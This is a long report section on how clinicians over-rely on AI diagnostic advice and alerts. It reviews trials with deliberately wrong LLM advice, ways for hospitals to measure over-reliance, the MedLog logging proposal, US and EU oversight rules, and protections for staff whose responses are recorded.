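*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of automation bias. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians were offered the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

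Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. Their rubric covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The researchers also counted how often participants' first choice of diagnosis was correct. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

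| | Correct advice throughout | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The loss of "14 to 18 points" that other papers quote combines these two outcomes. If the averages cover all six cases, the loss on the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may also have avoided the errors by not seeing its advice.

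The researchers attribute the decline to automation bias, which probably explains much of it, but the trial had no group working without ChatGPT to show how much. Correct advice may have raised the comparison group's scores, and a physician who spotted all three errors and ignored the advice would still have had less help than someone in that group. Twenty hours of training was not enough to prevent the loss. Whether it reduced over-reliance is unknown, because every participant had taken the course.

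A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 AI-trained physicians. Everyone could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case. The researchers based this rating on the average verdict of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light may have worked mainly by indicating which advice to distrust. If so, it would fail when all the models make the same mistake.

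### Explanations and experience

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested an earlier hope that clinicians would notice a bad model if the software explained its output. In the study, 457 clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states looked at chest X-rays and case descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians saw a heatmap with each prediction, showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

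The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models' predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Their heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, but did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

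A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not why, so a clinician has to work out why bright patches over the collarbones are a bad sign. The result doesn't rule out other kinds of explanation, such as the written ones a language model can now produce. But a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so a hospital should test explanations on cases where the AI is wrong before counting them as a safeguard.

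Wrong AI advice misleads experienced clinicians less often than inexperienced ones, but it still misleads many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

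### Physicians who did not learn from patients' recoveries

In all of these experiments, clinicians had to find the error within a single case. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would discover a faulty system from the outcomes of successive patients. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

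The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each type of patient.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
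| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians who followed the labels in the first experiment made the labels look correct. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them received the drug. To notice that the labels were wrong, physicians had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. The average physician gave the drug to only about 17 patients in the low-sensitivity group, so chance could easily have obscured this comparison for any one physician. Physicians had less excuse in the second experiment, because recovery was equally common with and without the drug.

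The researchers acknowledge that the task was artificial. Physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental, so it was reasonable to trust it at first. Their trust persisted, however, and that is the important result for monitoring. In the first experiment, after seeing 60 patients whose recoveries contradicted the classification, participants still rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average.

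A hospital that waits for users to report faults would therefore have heard very little. User reports can expose a fault visible in one chart, like the misfiring low-potassium alert in Boston, but they work poorly when the fault appears only in a comparison across many patients. Real clinicians are also less able to notice such faults than these participants were, because outcomes appear days later, often in someone else's clinic. Finding these faults takes an analyst who regularly compares outcomes between patients with different labels but the same treatment, adjusting for how ill they were.

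### Measuring over-reliance in live care

Hospitals can't plant wrong advice in real patients' charts to see who follows it. They have four more acceptable methods.

| Method | Risk to patients | Consent | Workload | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing followed alerts later found false | None added, but the review comes after any harm | Usually part of routine quality checks | Expert chart review | Real errors, though not whether the alert caused them |
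| Recording the clinician's judgement before the alert | A delay, which matters for urgent alerts | Staff should know how the hospital will use their answers | A short entry for each sampled case | Changes from a right decision to a wrong one |
| Randomising display or timing | Some patients miss a correct alert or wait for it | Ethics review, and possibly consent from patients | Little for clinicians, more for analysts | The average effect of false alerts on care |
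| Test cases in a training copy of the record | None, if the copy is fully separate | Staff should know that some alerts will be wrong | Protected time for each session | Whether clinicians can spot particular errors |

**Reviewing followed alerts.** Reviews of overrides leave out the alerts that clinicians followed, so someone has to search for those separately. Automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, provide a precedent. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the incorrect readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and in 10% of cases this led to unnecessary drugs. Electrocardiograms suit this review because an expert can reread the same recording months later, whatever treatment followed. Sepsis alerts suit it less well because prompt treatment can make a correct alert look false.

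**Judgement before the alert.** Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that clinicians write down a diagnosis and plan before they see the model's answer. Reviewers can then find the cases in which the clinician was right and the model wrong, and calculate how often the clinician gave way:

Wrongful switching = right judgements changed to match wrong advice ÷ all right judgements followed by wrong advice

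In their worked example of 1,000 cases, 60 are of this kind. If clinicians switched to the wrong answer in 15 of them, the rate would be 25%. The same entries can be used to measure under-reliance in the 80 cases where only the clinician was wrong at first. *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023) used a similar sequence with 50 American physicians, who answered questions about a patient with chest pain and then reconsidered after seeing GPT-4's advice.

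Amoei and colleagues also want hospitals to check whether clinicians and the model fail on the same patients. In the example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide in about 0.7% of cases, but they actually coincide in 1.5%. But they calculate that a clinician and model with independent errors would pass the proposed test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Few hospitals could adjudicate 20,000 cases, so the switching rate is the more practical measure.

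Asking clinicians to record a judgement before they see the AI's advice may change how much they rely on it. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to AI recommendations when they saw them before forming their own view. Recording a judgement first could therefore protect patients, but the measured rate would then understate over-reliance among clinicians who see the advice straight away.

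The method is also awkward for alerts. A sepsis alert often concerns a patient the nurse was not thinking about, so asking "Do you suspect sepsis?" just beforehand reveals that an alert is coming. A hospital could prevent this by asking the same question about some patients without alerts, but this means more interruptions. With a tool such as Penda's AI Consult, the model reads the clinician's notes and may repeat the clinician's conclusions. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, against 3% when it answered first. The audit version of the model should therefore not see the clinician's conclusion.

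Staff may worry about how a recorded first opinion would look in court. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) describes research suggesting that jurors' view of responsibility for a missed diagnosis can depend on whether the radiologist reviewed the images once or twice when using AI. A hospital should decide who can see the entries before it asks staff to record their opinions honestly.

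With **randomised display**, the software shows alerts for some patients and hides them for others. Penda did this by clinician, showing alerts to some and hiding them from others. Suppose that staff give antibiotics to 100 of 400 patients with a displayed false alert, and to 60 of 400 patients with a hidden one. The alerts account for about 40 of the 100 unnecessary treatments, and staff would have given the other 60 anyway, but a chart review can't distinguish the two groups.

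Hiding alerts at random also hides correct ones. If 20% of alerts are correct, hiding 400 false alerts means also hiding about 100 correct ones. Delaying the display by a random few minutes is safer, but it measures only the alert's effect on decisions made during the delay. The hospital could also randomise only near the threshold, where it is unsure whether to alert anyone. Hiding an alert at random would be hard to justify if there is already good evidence that it saves lives.

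**Test cases.** Airports face a similar problem, because baggage screeners rarely see a real weapon. Some X-ray machines add a fake gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener should flag it, and the software then shows that it was a test. Supervisors know the right answer to every test, and screeners have a reason to stay attentive because they might get one.

Copying these experiments directly in a hospital would mean issuing a false alert about a real patient, and a colleague might act on it before anyone withdrew it. A separate training copy of the record, with fictional patients, avoids that danger but loses the surprise. The sessions should mix correct and wrong alerts, because if every alert were wrong, staff who rejected everything would get full marks. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes an exercise of this general kind for second-year medical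 students, using an AI chatbot in a purpose-built web application.

Test cases are better for assessing a department than an individual clinician. If 40 clinicians each see five wrong alerts and together follow a quarter of them, the margin of error is about plus or minus 6 percentage points, or somewhat more if clinicians differ widely. A single clinician who follows one of the five wrong alerts could have a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

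### From written cases to real patients

Most of the evidence on wrong advice comes from written cases, and it is unclear whether these exaggerate or understate over-reliance. Participants cannot examine a patient or ask a colleague, so deferring to the software makes more sense than it would on a ward, and they face no consequences for a mistake. But the software is wrong far more often in these experiments than it should be in a deployed product (in half of the cases in the ChatGPT trial), which gives participants more chances to become suspicious. A busy clinician who has seen 200 good alerts in a row may check the next one less carefully than the participants did.

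Even randomised trials of language models have mostly used fixed texts, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out, whereas in a real consultation the physician gathers information along the way. In a trial in live care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would have looked much the same if physicians had accepted a handful of wrong assessments among hundreds of sound ones.

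The effect on patients also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the Jabbour experiment, accuracy rose by 2.9 points with the ordinary model and fell by 11.3 with the biased ones. At those rates, a tool would improve average accuracy as long as fewer than about one patient in five received a biased prediction. But if the patients who received biased predictions were all over 80, the average would conceal serious harm to that group. Written cases are a sound basis for expecting over-reliance and for choosing which errors to look for, but a hospital has to measure its own rate of over-reliance.

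### Can clinicians be the safeguard?

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that people are prone to error and that their vigilance is an unreliable way to keep AI safe. One reason is that people monitor a system poorly when it seldom fails, so an accurate model leaves clinicians less prepared for its rare mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this tendency automation complacency and distinguishes it from automation bias.

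Others object to the burden this puts on clinicians. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care, while overriding it takes documentation and explanation and leaves the doctor liable if the tool was right. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a legal and policy expert compared relying on the physician's check to sending every player except the goalkeeper off a football pitch.

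Clinicians catch many errors. At Johns Hopkins, providers dismissed about three-quarters of the false sepsis alerts they evaluated, if the researchers' criteria are right. Under-reliance is also a problem. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic found people distrusting and overriding algorithms even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate, most of all among highly trained experts. Telling clinicians to be more suspicious could therefore deprive patients of the benefit of correct alerts. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying difficulty: an algorithm can improve on a physician only by disagreeing, and physicians don't know how to weigh that disagreement.

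Better design may also help. Early autopilots led pilots to miss warnings and trust the system too much, and AHRQ credits research, redesign and training with reducing those problems. Some people interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* wanted AI to check clinicians' finished work instead of giving them more output to check. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a proposal by a scholar named Price to give clinicians limited, defined oversight roles for now and, in the longer term, to evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant supervision.

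These replies suggest that clinicians' checks have some value, which Adler-Milstein and colleagues do not dispute. They do not support the assumption that a clinician will catch every error the model makes. A hospital can expect clinicians to miss some errors and measure how many. If a ward receives 40 false alerts a month and staff follow a quarter of them, staff will act on about 10. That may be tolerable when the alert prompts an extra blood test, but an alert that prompts a dangerous drug needs a second check that does not depend on the same person.

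## Records and duties: the MedLog proposal and rules in the United States and the European Union

To judge a clinician's response to an alert, a reviewer needs to know exactly what the alert showed. An audit log may record when a doctor opened the alert but not the score or wording on the screen, and a later version of the model might score the same patient differently. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose MedLog, a common format for recording every use of a medical AI model, in *A global log for medical AI*. They based it on syslog, a standard that lets different computer systems log events in the same way. The United States and the European Union also have rules on records and oversight, but few of them concern what clinicians do with an alert.

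### The nine fields of a MedLog record

The table fills in the nine fields for the invented deterioration alert that Dr Adams opened in the section on audit logs.

| Field | Entry for this alert | Does it concern the clinician's response? |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event number, time the model ran (14:02:08), version of the MedLog format | No |
| Model | Deterioration model, version 3.2, with a link to its documentation | No |
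| User | The hospital's automatic scoring program | Only if a clinician started the model |
| Target | The patient's record number | No |
| Inputs | Pulse 118, breathing rate 26, blood results from 06:40 | No |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | How much each reading contributed to the score | No |
| Outputs | "High risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours", a score of 71, three main reasons | Indirectly, as what the clinician could see |
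| Outcomes | Alert opened at 14:09:40, vital signs and laboratory results viewed, lactate test ordered at 14:26:05, no transfer to intensive care | Yes |
| User feedback | "Will assess patient" at 14:11:22, no comment | Yes |

The user field identifies whatever started the model, which for a background alert is usually a program rather than the clinician who receives it. Dr Adams didn't request the alert, so Dr Adams's name would appear only in the later entries. In the first version of Penda's AI Consult, the clinician pressed a button to start the model, so the field would have contained the clinician's name. Noori and colleagues add that it is easier to attribute a use to one clinician in an outpatient clinic than on a ward where a team shares the work.

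The software creates a record when the model starts, then adds the output, the response and the outcome as they become available. A record therefore exists even if the model fails before it produces any output.

### Questions about reading and understanding

| Question about Dr Adams's alert | Could the record answer it? |
|---|---|
| What did the alert say, and on what data? | Yes |
| Did Dr Adams open it and look at the chart? | Yes, if the hospital adds entries from its audit log |
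| Did Dr Adams read the words "in the next 12 hours"? | No |
| Did Dr Adams take the score of 71 for a 71% chance of deterioration? | No, unless someone asked and stored the answer |
| Did the alert prompt the lactate test? | Not reliably, because Dr Adams might have ordered it anyway |

The main improvement on an ordinary audit log is a stored copy of the model's inputs and outputs. Chart reviewers who want to avoid hindsight have to work out what was known when the alert appeared, and the stored copy shows part of this. It doesn't include everything the doctor knew, since the model may not use the notes or the patient's appearance.

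Hospitals could also use the records to study missing alerts if they log every score. At the University Hospital of Bern, the software stored a MedLog record for each patient every five minutes, whether or not an alarm sounded. At a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, it created a record only when the estimated probability passed 50%. If a patient deteriorated without warning, a reviewer in Bern could look up the earlier scores, which would be missing from the records in Ho Chi Minh City.

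To learn whether clinicians understand an alert, a hospital would have to ask them and record the answers in MedLog's feedback field, which MedLog does not require. For clinics with few resources, Noori and colleagues allow a minimal version that contains only the header, the model and the outputs. A clinic could therefore use MedLog correctly without recording anything about how its staff responded.

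### Four pilots, two of them with alerts

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog at four sites.

| Site | What the model did | Duration | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 days | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warned of worsening tetanus | 289 days | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions for a report on the quality of sepsis care | 89 days | 60 | 3,766 |
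| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 244 days | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

Only the first two pilots involved alerts about a patient's condition. In Bern, clinicians had complained that the model, BEACON, sounded many alarms just after admission. The records confirmed this, with 16.5% of all alarms coming in the first hour. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later developed organ failure as for those who didn't. The hospital stopped sending first-hour alarms to physicians. A manager who had counted only ignored alarms could have blamed the clinicians for a problem with the alarms' timing.

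The records also showed a fault that clinicians could not easily have noticed. BEACON's risk estimate fell as the latest laboratory result grew older, even in patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. The average estimate was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A nurse who saw the score falling might reasonably have thought the patient was improving, when the model had no recent blood test. Training the nurse to read scores more carefully wouldn't help unless the screen also showed how old the data were.

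Evidence about clinicians' responses was weaker. The estimated chance of a lactate test within four hours was 74% after a circulatory alarm and 60% after randomly chosen times for the same patients. If the alarms caused the whole difference, about 14 in every 100 led to a test that clinicians would not otherwise have ordered in that time. But Noori and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may have noticed the same deterioration independently of the model. The pilot took place inside a randomised trial that alternates periods with and without BEACON alerts, and comparing these periods could better show whether the alerts led to more tests. The published analysis covers only patients in the group with alerts.

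In Vietnam, the software classed an alert as "handled" if it prompted an interaction and "ignored" otherwise. Alerts for patients with the most severe grade of tetanus were more likely to be ignored, perhaps because the danger was already obvious. However, the alerts went to a study clinician who was not treating the patients, so the figures are weak evidence of how the ward's own doctors would respond. For one patient, the researchers found five alerts that the clinician had dismissed or marked uncertain in the six hours before the patient reached the most severe grade. A hospital could search the same way to pick charts for adjudication, though a clinician may have been right to doubt an alert when it appeared.

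None of the pilots tested whether treating clinicians understood an alert. The people who proposed MedLog also ran the pilots, and independent users do not seem to have published any results yet. The proposal has influential supporters, since employees of Epic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind helped write it, as did Penda's Robert Korom.

### United States: feedback on rule-based alerts

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, sets the criteria for certifying health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme and avoid payment cuts. The criteria therefore affect what most hospitals can buy.

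The relevant criterion is 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), which ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) reproduces. Certified software must let users give electronic feedback on "evidence-based" decision support, and let a limited group of staff export the feedback in a form that a computer can process. The export must include at least:

- the intervention, such as a particular alert
- the action taken
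- any feedback from the user
- the user
- the date
- the location.

"Evidence-based" here refers to decision support that follows rules, often from clinical guidelines, rather than to any well-tested tool. ONC defines a predictive intervention as one based on models that "derive relationships from training data", and developers decide whether a tool fits that definition. The feedback requirement mentions only evidence-based interventions, so it covers a rule that warns of low potassium in patients taking digoxin, but not a sepsis model such as COMPOSER. It also leaves out drug-interaction and drug-allergy checks, which the criterion treats separately. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advertised the ability to give feedback on decision support alerts as a benefit starting in January 2025, but the passage did not limit it to rule-based alerts.

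The minimum data would not show whether anyone understood an alert, even for the alerts that the requirement covers. A complete entry could consist of an alert's name, the word "overridden", a user, a date and a ward. The criterion applies to the software rather than to hospitals, so a hospital that never exports the data does not violate it.

For predictive tools, the criterion instead required developers to provide information about the model, including its intended users, its intended role in decisions, and how often someone checks its validity. They also had to analyse risks, including those related to the model's "intelligibility". That could have led a developer to study misreading, though the text did not mention this. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published on 28 October 2026, reduced the certification criteria to lighten the burden on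 developers. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the revised criterion drops all the model information and risk management requirements for predictive tools from 28 December 2026.

Neither legal summary lists the feedback requirement among the removals, so it appears to survive for the rule-based alerts it covers. A hospital that depends on this requirement should check the amended text. For predictive alerts, hospitals will have to rely mostly on contracts. Some providers warned ONC that features could return as paid extras once certification no longer required them. A hospital buying a predictive alert would benefit from a contract term that lets it export each alert's text, score, recipient and response, with time stamps, at no extra charge.

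### The FDA's questions about real-world use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some predictive alerts as medical devices. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. The request included questions about how people interact with a device and how this affects its performance over time. The FDA said it was gathering views and not announcing new requirements, and the request does not seem to have led to a duty to monitor how clinicians respond to alerts.

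An older duty already covers some misreadings. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, including those that result from user error. If a patient died after a nurse misunderstood a sepsis alert that counts as a device, the hospital might have to report it. But someone would have to connect the death with the alert, and the duty doesn't help find misreadings that have not yet harmed anyone. Individual clinicians can't fill that gap either. According to Noori and colleagues, the FDA considers it infeasible for clinicians to oversee every output of generative AI.

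### European Union: Articles 12, 14 and 26

The EU's AI Act covers the people who use AI in more detail. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Most software that predicts sepsis or deterioration would probably fall into this group. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it (here, the hospital).

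Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and support monitoring after sale. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the logs must identify the people who verified the results. It sets none for medical alerts, so a provider of a sepsis alert could comply with a log that doesn't identify the clinician who responded, unless the hospital needs this for its own monitoring.

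**Article 14** requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act explicitly names. These requirements are unusually close to the problem of misread alerts, but they only oblige providers to make correct interpretation possible. A clear screen, a good manual and an override button might satisfy them even if most nurses on a ward misunderstood the system's score.

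Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to use the system and monitor its operation according to the provider's instructions. Hospitals must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these duties would not apply directly, so hospitals should check the rules again before 2028.

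### Making oversight possible and checking that it happens

The distinction between real-time and systemic oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) helps separate these duties. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs as they appear. A radiologist does this when fixing an error in one patient's report, and so does a nurse when judging a sepsis alert. In systemic oversight, someone looks across many cases and changes the system, the training or the work around it. For example, a hospital might study how its nurses judge sepsis alerts.

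Most of the rules above exist to make real-time oversight possible.

| Rule | Who must act | What it makes possible | Must anyone check clinicians' responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US certification, feedback | Software developers | Exporting responses to some rule-based alerts | No |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers | Tracing what the system did | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers | Interpreting and overriding the output | No |
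| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospitals | Oversight by trained people with authority | Not expressly |

It is debatable whether Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor how clinicians respond to alerts. The stronger reading is that monitoring a system's "operation" includes monitoring its use, though a hospital could argue that it need only check that the software runs and the scores remain accurate. The hospital has to take measures to ensure that staff follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions say that a clinician must assess the patient within an hour of each alert, the hospital can hardly know whether staff comply without looking at their responses. On this reading, what the hospital has to check depends largely on how precisely the provider writes the instructions. A phrase such as "for use with clinical judgement" would give it almost nothing to check.

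Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. A hospital that keeps good records could still create this illusion. For example, it might store every log for six months but name a doctor to oversee 500 alerts a day, which is too many for anyone to review properly.

Professional bodies can expect more than the law requires. The Royal College of Radiologists, which sets standards for the specialty in the United Kingdom, published guidance on monitoring AI in March 2026. A court or regulator may consider such guidance when deciding what a reasonable department would have done, although it is not law.

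### Staff surveillance and evidence in court

A record that names the clinician, the alert and the response also documents the clinician's performance. A manager could use it to rank doctors by how often they dismiss alerts, and a patient's lawyer could use it to ask why a nurse closed a warning two hours before a cardiac arrest. Noori and colleagues expect concerns about professional autonomy and recommend presenting MedLog as a learning tool, overseen by groups in which clinicians are well represented. They also list "liability management" among its benefits for institutions, which is unlikely to reassure staff who suspect the hospital would use the log to shift blame onto them.

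This fear can distort the data as well as harm morale. The nurse at UC Davis followed a sepsis alert that she believed was false, partly because she could face discipline for overriding it wrongly. If a hospital punishes dismissals, staff can protect themselves by accepting every alert. The hospital might then see the override rate fall and think its monitoring had worked, even though over-reliance had risen.

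The simplest protection is aggregate reporting, in which the hospital publishes results by ward or type of alert, without names. Little is lost, because results for individuals are often too uncertain to use, as they were at Johns Hopkins. Clinicians can still see their own figures privately, as they did at Penda, without managers receiving a ranked list. Aggregation doesn't protect clinicians in small groups, though. If two doctors cover a ward at night, everyone will know the night-shift figures are theirs. A hospital can set a minimum, such as ten clinicians per published figure, and combine smaller groups.

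With **limited access** to the data behind those figures, analysts can work with codes while one person outside the clinicians' line of management keeps the list that links codes to names. Noori and colleagues recommend role-based access, a log of who has viewed the records, and pointers to clinical data instead of copies. A determined colleague could still recognise a doctor from an unusual shift pattern, and someone must be able to look up a name quickly if a patient is in danger.

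European hospitals have legal reasons to set such limits. Records about identifiable staff are personal data, so a hospital needs a lawful purpose for them and should not collect more than that purpose requires. The AI Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. A hospital that used a language model to score doctors' override comments could therefore take on a second set of duties, including informing staff and their representatives. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.

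**Separation from discipline** means that managers may not use monitoring records to start or support a disciplinary case. One reason for this rule is that a two-second dismissal does not prove that a doctor ignored an alert. The rule needs exceptions, because the hospital has to protect patients if reviewers find, for example, that someone has entered invented breathing rates to clear alerts. The hospital should state the exceptions before monitoring begins and refer such cases to a separate investigation that relies on charts and interviews and hears the clinician's account.

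**Protected quality review** can keep some of a hospital's findings out of lawsuits. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects certain analyses that hospitals prepare for a patient safety organisation, a body that collects and studies reports of errors. Lawyers usually can't obtain these analyses or use them in court. The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other original records. A reviewer's judgement that a nurse misread an alert might be protected, but the log entry that recorded the nurse's click probably would not be. State laws on peer review may add protection, but they vary.

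Noori and colleagues suggest keeping MedLog separate from the legal medical record. The separation may limit who sees the records in ordinary work, but it doesn't by itself keep them out of a lawsuit. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to produce the audit trail of a patient's record because it could contain information about the care he received after surgery. A MedLog record of an unanswered alert would be at least as relevant, so a hospital should not promise its staff that the raw log is confidential in court.

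Deleting logs quickly is a poor solution. American hospitals generally have to keep relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and the AI Act's six-month minimum will limit early deletion in Europe. Deletion would also remove evidence that could help clinicians. If Dr Adams's patient had died, the log would show that Dr Adams checked the vital signs and laboratory results before responding and ordered a lactate test within 17 minutes of opening the alert. Logs could also show that an alert never reached a doctor accused of ignoring it.

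If a hospital finds that staff often follow false alerts for a dangerous drug and does nothing, the finding may be used as evidence that it knew of the risk. Some managers might therefore prefer not to measure, but patients would remain in the same danger and the hospital could be accused of never checking. It is safer to decide before monitoring starts who will receive a bad result, how soon they must act, and where they will record what they changed.

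## What the cases share, where they differ, and a monitoring scheme built from them

Each of the main cases left a different part of the clinician's response unrecorded, so a hospital can't simply copy the methods of any one of them.

| Case | Type of alert | Who received it | What was recorded | What counted as a correct response | Failure that stayed invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication alerts, Boston intensive care | Rule-based | Prescribers | Overrides and preset reasons | One that met the reviewers' written criteria | False alerts that prescribers followed |
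| Inbox alerts, Massachusetts | Rule-based, non-interruptive | Primary care physicians | Time of opening, later activity in the chart | Not defined, beyond some relevant activity | Alerts opened but not read |
| COMPOSER, San Diego | Predictive (sepsis) | Nurses | Button pressed, time of antibiotics | Not defined for individual alerts | Calls to the physician that never took place |
| TREWS, Johns Hopkins | Predictive (sepsis), non-interruptive | Physicians and other providers | Verdict on each alert, with its time | Confirming the alert if the patient met sepsis criteria | Decisions made before the provider opened the alert |
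| Sepsis alert, University of Pennsylvania | Predictive | Nurses and providers | Answers to questionnaires | Not defined | Views of clinicians who did not reply |
| AI Consult, Kenya | Language-model comments | Clinical officers | Final colour of the visit, changes to the notes | One that a panel of physicians judged justified | Notes that changed when the care did not |

Three of the six cases had no definition of a correct response to an individual alert, so they could measure activity or opinion but not error. Very little evidence shows whether clinicians understood the alerts, beyond a few interviews such as those at Johns Hopkins. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice measured errors directly, but mostly on written patient cases.

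### From rule-based alerts to predictive ones

Much of the method for medication alerts also works for predictive ones. For both, reviewers can judge the alert and the response separately, state the denominator for every rate, look for clues in override comments, and sample charts at random.

The written rule does not carry over, and the opioid alert in *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* shows why a hospital can't just use the patient's outcome instead. The trial, known as DEMONSTRATE, tests a model that flags patients at high risk of an overdose within three months. About 1 in 333 flagged patients may have one in that time, compared with 1 in 2,600 at baseline. If an alert counted as correct only when an overdose followed, about 332 of every 333 would be false, and a doctor who offered naloxone to all flagged patients would appear to rely far too heavily on the software. A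 better standard is whether the patient's risk justified the offer. The hospital has to write such a standard for each predictive alert before anyone reviews a chart.

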